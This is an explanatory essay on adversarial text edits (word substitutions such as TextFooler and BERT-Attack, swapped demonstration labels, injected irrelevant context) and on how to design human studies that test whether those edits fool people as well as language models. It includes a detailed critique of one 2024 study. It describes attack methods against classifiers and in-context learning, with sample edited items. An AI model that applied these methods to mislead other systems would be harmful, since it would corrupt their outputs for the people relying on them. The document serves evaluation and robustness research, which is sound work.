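# Do Text Edits That Fool Language Models Also Fool People? Designing and Judging a Human Study

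## How small edits to a text make language models err

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known ones are images. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide that accompanies a software library for testing natural language processing (NLP) systems, shows a photograph of a pig that an image-recognition model labels correctly. After someone adds faint noise to the photograph, the model labels it an airliner with very high confidence, although people cannot tell the two pictures apart.

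Texts have adversarial examples as well. Replacing a few words of a film review, or adding an unrelated sentence to a news passage, can change a model's answer from right to wrong. Researchers often say that such edits keep the meaning and that people would answer as before. The way to check this is to give people and models the same texts.

The problem is older than today's language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on spam filters. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets past the filter has made an adversarial example, though the recipient still reads it as an advertisement. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, and most later work on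 images built on their work.

### Classifiers, and language models that do the same job

A text classifier takes a text and returns one label from a fixed set. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the examples of sorting reviews into positive and negative, and email into spam and not spam. Usually, people label training texts by hand, and the program learns from them which features of a text go with which label.

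Their worked example is small enough to show how an edit can cause an error. It uses naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and ignores their order. The training set has five reviews, three negative (one reads "entirely predictable and lacks energy") and two positive (one reads "the most fun film of the summer"). The new review to classify is "predictable with no fun". For each label, the method multiplies the share of training reviews with that label by the relative frequency of each word of the new review under that label. It first adds one to every word count so that a missing word does not reduce the product to zero, and it ignores words that occur in none of the five reviews. The score is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the classifier correctly labels the review negative.

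Jurafsky and Martin stop there, but the same rule gives a different result for "foreseeable without fun", which a person would read as the same complaint. Neither "foreseeable" nor "without" occurs in the training reviews, so the classifier ignores both and scores only "fun". The scores become 3/5 × 1/34, or about 0.018, for negative and 2/5 × 2/29, or about 0.028, for positive, so the classifier labels the review positive. Modern models are far less crude, and this toy example is not evidence of their weaknesses, but it does show how a classifier's output can depend on particular words while a reader's judgment depends on what the words mean together.

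A language model can classify texts without a task-specific training set. Such a model predicts how a text continues, so the user writes the task as a text whose natural continuation is the label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, tested this with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with an instruction and one solved example, called a demonstration ("one-shot"), and with an instruction and as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). Performance improved with more demonstrations, even though the model's parameters did not change. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists several competing explanations for why this works, including that the model performs a kind of Bayesian inference and that it performs something like a hidden round of training.

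Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, write the whole input, or prompt, as

P = I ⊕ π(x₁, y₁) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ π(x, ∗)

Here I is the instruction, each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration with its label, x is the text to classify, and the asterisk marks the blank where the answer goes. The function π is a template that turns each pair into ordinary prose, and ⊕ means "followed by". The model's answer is the label y with the highest probability p(y | P). Since that probability depends on all of P, someone who wants a wrong answer can tamper with x or with only the demonstrations.

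### One item in four versions

Many studies use items that consist of a passage and a claim to be judged true or false. The format comes from a task called recognising textual entailment (RTE). *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the guidelines given to the people who labelled the original data. Under these guidelines, a claim counts as true if a person who reads the passage would typically infer that it is most likely true. The inference may draw on common knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive. A claim counts as false if it includes anything the reader cannot infer, even if the passage does not contradict it.

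In an invented example of this kind, two demonstrations come before the item. The first pairs the passage "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Saturdays" with the claim "The museum opens later on Saturdays", and the answer is "true". The second pairs "Ana Ruiz won the chess cup for the second year running" with the claim "Ruiz had never won the cup before", and the answer is "false". The item's claim is "Engineers found damage to the old bridge". The table gives the item's four versions, with the changes in italics.

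| Version | Answers given in the demonstrations | Passage | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true, false | The council closed the old bridge in March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. | True |
| Two words substituted | true, false | The council *shut* the old bridge in March after engineers found *fissures* in two of its supports. | True |
| Labels swapped | *false, true* | The council closed the old bridge in March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. | True |
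| Irrelevant sentence added | true, false | The council closed the old bridge in March after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. *The same engineers found no damage to the railway bridge downstream.* | True |

A careful reader should answer "true" every time. For the original, the reader needs to know that cracks in a support are damage, which is common knowledge. The substituted words don't change that inference, because a fissure is a crack and the claim doesn't depend on whether the council "closed" or "shut" the bridge.

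The version with swapped labels changes only the answers to the museum and chess examples, which are now wrong. The passage and the claim are the same, so if the instruction is to judge the claim by the passage, the answer is still "true". But a reader who inferred from the examples that "false" means "true" could defend answering "false", so the wording of the instruction matters more here than for the other edits.

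The added sentence is about a different bridge, not the old one. It repeats "engineers", "found" and "damage" with a "no" among them, which might mislead someone reading fast. Irrelevant material can also go into the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues, for example, replaced half of the pool of solved examples with off-topic ones.

The three kinds of edit that matter here are word substitutions, label swaps and irrelevant context. All three edits to the bridge item are valid, meaning that the original answer is still correct. Changing even one word can make an edit invalid. If the passage said "suspected" instead of "found", for example, the claim that engineers found damage would no longer follow.

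### Attacks and target models

In published work, a program usually makes the edits. This procedure, called an attack, searches for an edit that makes a chosen model, the target model, answer wrongly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, one of the most widely used attacks, which tries near-synonyms for the words that most influence the target model until the answer changes. Its targets included BERT, a Google model that was then the state of the art. On a dataset called SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. It changed 18.5% of the words on average, or one or two words per text, since the edited texts averaged eight words.

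Studies often measure this damage by accuracy drop and attack success rate. In an example from TextAttack, a model classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly (78.5%) before the attack and 29 (14.5%) after it. The accuracy drop is the difference, 64 percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack overturned, which here is 128 of 157, or 81.5%.

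BERT is now a very old model, and the one in the film-review example belongs to a still older type, but evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews numerous studies in which synonym substitutions and paraphrases reduced the accuracy of large language models or changed which of several models performed best. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested the effect of irrelevant context on a broad range of models and datasets. Overall accuracy could stay level, hiding considerable changes in the results on individual items. Some results got worse and others got better, and the affected items differed from model to model.

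### Why text is not like images

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every number by an amount too small to see. Vassilev and colleagues write that a person may be unable to see that the picture has changed, and still recognises what is in it. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, notes that researchers can measure the size of a change to an image simply as the distance between the original and the altered version.

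Even the smallest edit to a text changes a whole character or word, such as "cracks" to "fissures", so *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) calls every change to a text unavoidably perceptible. Attackers therefore try to keep the edited text similar to the original. TextAttack distinguishes between edited texts that look like the original, with a few characters changed as in a typing error, and those that mean the same, as a paraphrase does.

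Edits to single characters seem fairly unlikely to mislead human readers. *HotFlip* (2017), a study of attacks that mostly make such edits, asked people to classify a set of texts, half of which had been altered and had fooled the classifier. The participants' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones. The paper also warns that changing whole words is much more likely to alter a text's meaning.

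That warning matters because an edit that changes a text's meaning can also change the correct answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), another survey, requires an edit to preserve the "should-be" output, the answer that the text ought to receive. Jin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the claim "a kid is running" follows from it. If an attack replaces "kid" in the claim with "girl", the claim no longer follows, since the kid may be a boy. A model that changes its answer is then right, but the attack counts it as fooled. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 SNLI texts before and after editing, the labels agreed 85% of the time. This figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 15% came from changes of meaning, since some of it may be ordinary disagreement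 between readers.

Edits that people make by hand can also change a text's sentiment. In the 2021 study that contrasted human and machine edits, participants tried to make a sentiment classifier give the wrong label by changing words in texts, and they succeeded in about half of the cases. Other people then read the edited texts and judged that only 58% of the edits that had flipped the classifier's label preserved the original sentiment.

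So "people would not notice" has to be tested, and it contains more than one claim. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests separately whether readers find edited texts valid and whether they find them natural, which includes whether they suspect a computer altered the text and can identify the altered words. These judgments can differ. One reader may find "fissures" a strange choice and still answer the bridge item correctly, while another may see nothing odd about "girl" and give the answer that suited "kid".

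### Why it matters whether people err too

If an edit changes a model's answer to an item but not people's answers, it has exposed a fault in the model, which relied on something that human readers ignore or see through. Such a fault would be serious in medicine. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* cites a 2024 study by Ness and colleagues, who added irrelevant and stereotyped details about patients to medical exam questions. Some models were highly sensitive to these details, which, according to the review, would not mislead human clinicians. If that is right, a clinician checking the models' work could catch the defect. Testing the claim requires giving clinicians the same questions.

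If people err as well, the edit may have changed the meaning, as "girl" would. The supposed error is then a correct answer to a new question, and the item should be dropped from the study. Alternatively, the correct answer may be unchanged, and the edit has exposed a weakness that people and models share, such as skimming past "railway bridge" and remembering only "no damage". This second kind of edit is arguably more worrying, because a human reviewer cannot be relied on to catch the model's mistake. The wrong answers look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an independent judgement of what the edited text says.

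## What counts as a person being fooled

To decide whether an edit fooled a reader, a researcher needs to know both the reader's answer and whether the edit changed the correct answer. A new answer of "false" to the bridge item is an error if the edit added the sentence about the railway bridge, but correct if the edit replaced "found" with "suspected".

| Effect of the edit | Reader answers the edited version correctly | Reader answers the edited version wrongly |
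|---|---|---|
| Correct answer kept | The edit did no harm | Fooled, provided the reader gets the original right |
| Correct answer changed | The reader followed the change | The reader missed the change |
| Correct answer unclear | Not scorable | Not scorable |

Only one cell counts as fooled, but cases in the other rows are not rare. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check of one team's edits, in which 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

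Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use a notation that fits the table well, although their own experiments are on images. They imagine a labelling oracle O that gives every input its true label, or the symbol ⊥ if the input has none. Writing r(x) for a reader's answer to the original text x, and x* for the edited text, the edit has fooled the reader when

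r(x) = O(x), O(x*) = O(x) and r(x*) ≠ O(x*)

The first condition excludes readers who could not answer the item correctly even without the edit. This is hard to check for one person, because someone who has just answered the original will remember it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* therefore kept the two versions of a text apart when collecting labels from participants. If different people read the two versions, researchers can compare the proportions who answer each version correctly, but they cannot tell which individuals the edit fooled.

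### Noticing the edit is a separate matter

This definition doesn't require the edit to go unnoticed. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) make the same point about images in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They write that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could exist for people, because changing what a person sees in a picture changes what that person perceives.

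Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object on practical grounds to the requirement that edits be imperceptible. Someone who wants to post an abusive comment has to get it past a filter and have readers understand the abuse. It hardly matters whether readers notice the odd spelling. Their attack therefore uses crude tricks, such as putting a space inside a word or adding "peace" many times. They treat fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and needing few queries as the main goals, and small changes and fluent text as secondary. Three annotators scored how much of the abusive meaning survived, from 0 to 2. The crude attack averaged 1.98 on toxic comments, against 0.35 for BERT-Attack, which substitutes whole words.

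In reply, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, point out that some texts, such as fake reviews and phishing emails, have to convince people as well as pass a filter, so they must not look suspicious. But an edit can be visible without being suspicious. Readers can easily see "gaced" for "graced" in a film review and take it for a typing error. The two papers disagree less than it seems, since they are about different kinds of attacker.

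A study of readers should therefore record suspicion separately from the answer, and ask about it after the reader has answered the item. A reader who spots the added sentence about the railway bridge but still wrongly answers "false" has been fooled by the edit.

### If readers decide what is correct

Suppose ten people read the bridge item with the added sentence, and seven of them answer "false". If the majority defines the correct answer, "false" becomes correct, and the three people who read carefully are counted as wrong. Under this rule, an edit can never count as fooling more than a minority of readers.

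Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. They reject defining it as an input on which a model departs from human judgment, since nobody could then make one for humans. Their example is the task of deciding whether a number is prime. Human opinion doesn't determine the answer, and a person in a hurry will often get it wrong.

Published studies of edited texts have mostly not allowed for this. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of original reviews and 71.86% of edited ones. The researchers had stated in advance that a significant difference would indicate invalid edits, and they interpreted the result that way. They may well be right, but under that rule no result could have shown that a valid edit had misled readers. Jin and colleagues similarly took agreement between people's labels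 before and after editing as a sign that the texts' true labels had not changed. Elsayed and colleagues, who studied pictures, instead assumed that a small change leaves the true label as it was, so any new answer is an error. Both assumptions settle in advance whether a new answer reflects a changed label or a reader's or viewer's error, which is the question a human study is supposed to answer.

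### Establishing the answer independently

Tramèr and colleagues prove that software cannot, in general, certify that an edit is valid by measuring how similar the two versions are. They call a distance measure aligned with the true labels if every input with the original's label is closer to the original than any input with a different label. Counting changed words fails this test on the bridge item, where the edit with "shut" and "fissures" changes two words and keeps the answer, while the edit with "suspected" changes only one word but also changes the answer. Constructing an aligned measure is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had one could label a new input perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

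A study can avoid this difficulty by choosing items whose answers do not depend on opinion. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used 100 grade-school arithmetic problems for this reason. Each has a single numerical answer, so a wrong answer after a meaning-preserving edit cannot be a difference of opinion. Questions about facts stated in a passage also work. If a notice says a train departs at 9.40, the correct answer to "When does the train leave?" is 9.40, no matter how many readers answer differently.

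The edits still need checking, since replacing "gave away" with "received" changes the answer to an arithmetic problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checked its edits by having Google's Gemini model solve the problems. Gemini typically repeated its original answer less than 10% of the time after edits to the numbers, which should change the answer, and often more than 95% of the time after paraphrases, which should not. That is good evidence that the edits worked as intended. Such items are narrow, though, because they exclude sentiment, the task in much of the existing research, which has no answer independent of how people read the text.

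For other tasks, experts with plenty of time can compare the two versions, and their judgment can serve as the correct answer for checking hurried responses. Elsayed and colleagues relied on a similar contrast between hurried and unhurried judgment. Their participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, and the changes were small enough that a person with unlimited time would still see the original object.

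The experts should judge whether the edit changes the correct answer, because the answer can change even when the meaning stays similar. Jin and colleagues asked raters whether each edited text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the SNLI texts scored 0.86 out of 1. Yet replacing "kid" with "girl" gives a similar sentence with a different answer. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example of the opposite. The sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does after "great" is changed to "bad", which reverses part of the meaning. Experts who see the original first may also read its meaning into the edited text, so it would be safer for them to answer the edited version on its own before comparing the two.

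The remaining option is a panel of ordinary readers, separate from those whose errors the study measures. Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people classify handwritten digits, half of them unmodified, and accepted that an edit had changed a digit only if at least 70% agreed on the same new label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) applies a similar check to claims rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. Annotators judged 30 claims per technique, and each judgment counted as label preserved, label flipped or ambiguous. The researchers kept the 15 techniques that preserved the label in more than 80% of cases. Across those 15, the label was preserved in 90.22% of cases, and most of the rest were ambiguous rather than flipped. Since about one claim in ten still did not keep its original label, a study of people would do better to screen individual items than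 whole techniques.

Using a separate panel is still circular if its members read under the same conditions as the test readers, because whatever misleads one group will probably mislead the other. Panel members need more time and should preferably see both the original and the edited text. They should also finish before anyone sees the test readers' answers, so that nobody is tempted to reclassify an item because its result is awkward.

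Language models might do some of the panel's work. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two of them as judges on 529 pairs of original and edited reviews, where each edit was meant to change the opinion of the food or the service. Requiring both judges to approve an edit removed 84% of the edits that had failed according to the human majority, but also half of those that had succeeded. A filter like this can reduce a large stock of items cheaply, but the remaining items may be unusually easy. It is also a problem in a study that compares people with models, because an edit that misleads the judges can pass as valid.

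### Measuring people and models alike

With the correct answers settled, let A be the accuracy of a group of readers, or of a model, on the original versions and A′ the accuracy on the edited ones. The measures are then

accuracy drop: D = A − A′

attack success rate: S = D / A

difference between people and model: G = D(people) − D(model)

If edits lower people's accuracy from 90% to 80% and a model's from 90% to 30%, the drops are 10 and 60 percentage points, the edits' success rates are 11% and 67%, and G is −50 points. A negative G means the model lost more accuracy than people did.

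A study must use the same measure for people and models. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% for both, a paper that reports the accuracy drop for people (20 points) and the attack success rate for the model (25%) makes identical results look different. This problem is hard to avoid when comparing existing studies, since one reports agreement between labels, another accuracy, and a third a validity score from 0 to 2. Even a shared measure can mislead when the starting accuracies differ. A fall from 90% to 60% and one from 60% to 30% are equal drops, but the attack success rates are 33% and 50%. The simplest remedy is to report accuracy before and after the edits for both people and models.

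An automated attack normally starts from items that the model answers correctly, so the model's answers can only change from right to wrong. People's answers can also change from wrong to right, through luck or closer attention. If 8 readers in 100 switch from right to wrong and 3 switch from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 5 points. When different people read the original and edited versions, only this net change can be measured, and the fair comparison is with the model's net change on the same items.

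### Missing a change that matters

Accuracy on valid edits doesn't show whether a person noticed the edits. Someone who ignored them and repeated the original answers would score perfectly, but would also miss "suspected". Missing it is the error in the middle row of the table, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that protecting a model against the usual kind of error can make this kind worse.

They studied a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee: for 87% of test images, it would keep its correct label even if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into another digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human panel agreed on a new label. The classifier agreed with the panel on only 12% of the 50, because it mostly kept the original labels. The guarantee was mathematically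 correct, but it covered changes large enough to turn a 3 into a 5.

Chen, Ji and Evans found the same trade-off in text. They call a model fickle if it changes its answer when it should not, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when it should change. Their BERT model correctly labeled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. When "difference" became "sameness" in one of them, the model still labeled them duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. On an inference task, training BERT to withstand synonym substitutions cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%.

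Those models are old, but *MATH-Perturb* (2025) provides more recent evidence from 279 hard mathematics problems, altered so that the familiar method no longer worked. Every model tested did worse, and many errors came from applying the memorised method anyway. Gemini's low rate of repeated answers after number edits suggests that simpler changes no longer fool a strong model. The harder changes need testing again on models from late 2026.

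A human study can also test whether people miss edits that change the answer by including some items with such edits and scoring them separately. This takes little extra work, and the items also show which participants are skimming.

### What happens when only successful attacks are kept

Researchers commonly run an attack and then show people only the texts that fooled the model. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* drew its edited texts from 25,283 successful attacks. The target model scores 0% on such texts because they were selected for its errors, so almost any human score will look good in comparison.

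If a model answers 90 of 100 items correctly and an attack makes it get 60 of those 90 wrong, its accuracy over all 100 items falls 60 points, from 90% to 30%. A researcher would normally keep only the 60 items where the attack succeeded, and on those the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. A reader who sees only the second result will think the attack always works.

Selection can distort the human score too, because the successes include edits like "girl" for "kid", where the model was right to change its answer. Chen, Gao and colleagues note that such edits inflate attack success rates. The problem should grow as models improve, because if a model never made mistakes, every "successful" edit against it would be invalid.

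Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured a related effect on unedited items. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the items that were easy for that model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Except for the weakest models, each model ranked several places lower on the set it was used to filter. The remaining items were disproportionately those on which the five original annotators had disagreed, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how hard the items are.

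When comparing the model with people, it is better to keep every item that the attack attempted. Where the attack failed, readers can see the last version it tried. Attack software normally skips items that the model got wrong before any edits, of which there are ten here. Dropping them would give the model a perfect score on the originals, which people will not have, so it is fairer to edit them by the same substitution rules and keep them.

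Even then, the target model is at a disadvantage. In tests by Chen, Gao and colleagues, TextFooler queried its target between 78 and 1,889 times per item on average, depending on the dataset, while a human reader sees one edited version that nobody has tuned to that reader. The edits are also not tuned to a second model that played no part in the search. In the example, if the target drops by 60 points and the second model and the readers each drop by 5, most of the damage is specific to the target.

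## A study of 100 texts that compared people and a model on all three kinds of edit

Yu and colleagues attacked a language model with word substitutions, label swaps and irrelevant context, and had students judge 100 texts under the same attacks. Their 2024 paper covers the human study in about half a page of an appendix. The study is too small and described in too little detail to settle much, but it bears directly on whether the same edits fool people and models, and its gaps show what a better study needs.

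The paper is mainly about how to choose demonstrations, or solved examples. A user can pick them at random or use a retriever, a search program that finds the examples most similar to the item. Yu and colleagues tested which choice leaves a model easier to fool by running seven attacks on six datasets, mostly against LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. With their best retriever, attacks on the item succeeded about five percentage points less often than with random examples, but attacks on the demonstrations succeeded slightly more often, apparently because the model relied too heavily on examples that resembled the item.

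### The students' task and their answers

The students read items from the RTE dataset, each a passage with a claim, and answered "true" or "false" based solely on "the provided context". Three of the attacks, TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, substitute words in the item. A fourth, AdvICL, rewords claims in the demonstrations. Two more search for the label swaps that most hurt the target model, and one of these keeps the balance of "true" and "false" answers unchanged. The last mixes off-topic material from news articles into the pool of demonstrations.

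The model's figures in the table cover the whole RTE test set of 277 items. They come from the version with a retriever called Instructor, which was the baseline in the human study. Dividing each drop by 88% gives the success rates for people, which the paper does not report.

| Edit | People: accuracy | People: attack success rate | Model: accuracy | Model: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
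| None | 88% (possibly not a human score) | – | 73% | – |
| TextBugger | 84% | 5% | 16% | 78% |
| TextFooler | 87% | 1% | 20% | 72% |
| BERT-Attack | 82% | 7% | 2% | 97% |
| Reworded demonstrations (AdvICL) | 81% | 8% | 53% | 28% |
| Swapped labels | 63% | 28% | 7% | 91% |
| Swapped labels, balance kept | 75% | 15% | 25% | 66% |
| Irrelevant demonstrations | 88% | 0% | 66% | 10% |

Yu and colleagues compared percentage-point drops in accuracy for people with attack success rates for the model. Using the same measure for both changes little here because the starting accuracy of 88% is so high. With word substitutions, the students lost between 1% and 7% of their accuracy, and the model lost between 72% and 97%. Swapped labels were by far the worst edit for people, but the model did worse under BERT-Attack than with swapped labels.

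The success rates have a lower ceiling for the students than for the model. Someone who guesses on true-or-false items gets about half of them right, so confusion alone could hardly push the students' accuracy below 50%, which would be a success rate of 43%. The model's accuracy under BERT-Attack was 2%, far worse than guessing, and it could fall that low only because the attack kept trying substitutions until the model's answer changed.

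Given that floor, 63% with swapped labels is a large drop. The students could have scored 63% by guessing on about two-thirds of the items and answering the rest as well as usual, or by reversing their usual answer on about a third of the items because the demonstrations seemed to call for it. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to confusion, but the overall percentage is also consistent with some students following the demonstrations on purpose because they thought "the provided context" included them.

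### Which drops are larger than chance

Two sets of 100 answers will usually differ by a few points even if the edit has no effect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of correct answers to the original and edited versions, with n answers each. If all the answers are independent, the size of the drop relative to chance variation is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

A drop is conventionally considered statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because an edit with no effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

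The 7-point drop for reworded demonstrations has a z of 0.07/0.051, or about 1.4, so it could be due to chance. The drops for the three word-substitution attacks could also be due to chance, since the largest has a z of 1.2. Pooling these three attacks gives 84.3% correct in 300 answers and a z of only 0.9. The 13-point drop for balanced label swaps is borderline. Its z of 2.4 would be significant in a single test, but a cautious threshold for seven comparisons is about 2.7. Only the 25-point drop for unrestricted swaps is clear, with a z of 4.3.

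The 7-point drop is within chance but may still be real. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 17 points, so the reworded demonstrations may have had no effect on people, or an effect nearly as large as the model's 21-point drop. With irrelevant demonstrations, the students' answers are compatible with an 8-point drop, the same as the model's. The difference between people and the model is much more certain for word substitutions, where none of the three intervals for people extends beyond 16 points and the model dropped by 53 to 71.

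Because the formula assumes that answers are independent, it could overstate or understate the uncertainty. The same 100 items probably appeared in every condition, and if so, comparing the answers item by item would be more informative than comparing totals. A net loss of 7 could mean that seven answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. It could also mean that fifteen went from right to wrong and eight went the other way, which could easily happen by chance. But if only a few students supplied all the answers, one careless student could lower the score for a whole condition, and the uncertainty would be larger than the formula suggests.

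### Whose accuracy was 88%

All of these drops are measured from 88%, but it is unclear whether that is a human score. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the baseline model in the text, while the caption of their results table gives it as the accuracy on the unperturbed examples, without specifying whose. If the text is right, the students may never have judged the unedited items, and the "human" drops are differences between a model's score and people's scores.

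The model's 88% score is hard to accept without further explanation, because it scored only 73.3% (203 of 277) on the full test set. If the 100 items came from that set and the model got 88 of them right, it got only 115 of the other 177 right, or 65%. Fewer than one in a thousand random draws would produce a gap this large. So either the 100 items were unusually easy for the model, or 88% is the students' score and was attributed to the model by mistake.

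A slip is quite plausible. Yu and colleagues themselves calculate the drop in human performance from 88%, and the paper has a similar inconsistency elsewhere, giving RTE 277 test items in one place and 872 in another. Still, the paper doesn't contain enough information to decide.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) collected answers from five crowdworkers on each of 500 randomly chosen, unedited RTE items, and the majority answer was correct 93.6% of the time. The workers had first practised on 20 items with the answers available. If the students' real baseline was that high, rather than 88%, every drop would be about 6 points larger. But a majority of five usually does better than one person, so 93.6% is probably too high for students answering alone. Nangia and Bowman also list the agreement between annotators on four releases of the RTE data, which ranges from 80% to 97%.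 The students' baseline could therefore plausibly have been on either side of 88%.

The result for swapped labels does not depend on the true baseline. The students scored 63% with swapped labels and 88% with irrelevant demonstrations, again a difference of 25 points, and the item itself was unaltered in both conditions. The result for word substitutions is less secure. If the true baseline were 84%, the substitutions would have had no effect on average, and if it were 94%, they would have lowered scores by about 10 points.

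Even with a sound baseline, the comparison would use different sets of items, because the students answered 100 and the model's success rates come from 277. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) calls different test sets the most glaring problem in comparisons of people and machines on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes RTE. The human score for RTE comes from 500 of the 3,000 items, while models answer all 3,000. A random sample of that size should do little harm. A mismatch is more serious if the students' items were 15 points easier for the model than the full set.

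### What the edits did to the texts

Yu and colleagues report no check that the edited items kept their correct answers. They print one example of each attack, and the one for BERT-Attack shows why a check matters. The passage describes a way of extracting gold known as "heap leach" mining. The claim, which is true, is that the mining industry uses a method known as heap leaching. The attack changed "leaching" to "leachmanufacturing", and the model's output was "false".

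A lenient reader will take the strange word for a mistake and answer "true", but a strict reader will answer "false" because the passage mentions no method called "heap leachmanufacturing", and under the RTE guidelines a claim is false if it includes anything the reader cannot infer. Both answers are defensible, so the item should not count for or against anyone. If it was among the 100, a student who answered "false" presumably lost a point.

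The TextFooler example is also damaged. A claim about what the Supreme Court decided became "the high court decision that only magistrates can impose the death condemnation", which has no main verb and so is strictly no longer a claim. Other edits look harmless. TextBugger changed "used" to "utilize", and AdvICL changed Slovenia's population from 5.5 million to 5.5 billion in a demonstration statement that was already false. Because the edits vary this much in quality, some of the errors on word substitutions, both the students' few and the model's many, may be reasonable readings of damaged text.

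People would not score 100% even if damaged items were screened out. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreements about what a text implies very often persist when more people rate an item and when the amount of context changes, so carelessness cannot explain all of them.

The printed example of a label swap suggests why this edit hurt people's performance so much. Its passage states that Katharine Hepburn's family will receive the proceeds from a sale, and the claim to be judged is that the proceeds go to her family. Because the retriever selects similar examples, one of the demonstrations has exactly the same claim, after a passage about the money going into a trust for the family. The attack changed that demonstration's answer from "true" to "false", so anyone who read it would have seen the same claim marked false on nearly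 the same evidence just before having to judge it. Random demonstrations would rarely match the item so closely, so the 25-point drop may not carry over to them.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper does not report how many students took part or which versions each one read. A student who read several attacked versions of the same passage could have remembered an earlier answer, which would make the edits look less harmful than they are. If each student read only one condition, differences between the students could explain differences between conditions. The number of demonstrations the students read is also unclear. The printed examples have four each, but the model's results come from what the paper calls an eight-shot setting.

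Such omissions are common. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts against a list of 20 points, giving credit for any information at all on each point. Only around half of the papers included the guidelines their evaluators followed. Hardly any reported statistical confidence or calculated the sample size they needed in advance. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

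### The models belong to history

LLaMA-2-7B is more than three years old. Yu and colleagues also attacked a larger LLaMA-2 and three models of similar size, Vicuna, Mistral and Gemma, which are just as outdated. The error rates of these models are no guide to those of late 2026 models. The students' answers don't go out of date in the same way, so they are still as useful as they were.

The model's scores also depended on the dataset and the demonstrations. With the same retriever, TextFooler's success rate was 72% on RTE but 33% on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Adding successfully attacked examples to the pool of demonstrations cut the average success rate of the word-substitution attacks on RTE from 74% to 59%.

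Yu and colleagues took edits found by attacking one of these old models and tried them on others of similar size, where most of the attacks had success rates between 15% and 40% on RTE. These rates are a fairer comparison for the students' results, because nobody tuned the edits to the second model or to the students. For word substitutions, the success rate is 1% to 7% for people and roughly 15% to 40% for a model, which is still a clear gap but a much smaller one than in the table. For label swaps there may be no gap at all, because the students' 28% lies within the models' range.

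### Faults for a better study to repair

- The unedited items may have had no human readers.
- The paper does not explain how the 100 items were chosen, and they may not be typical of the dataset.
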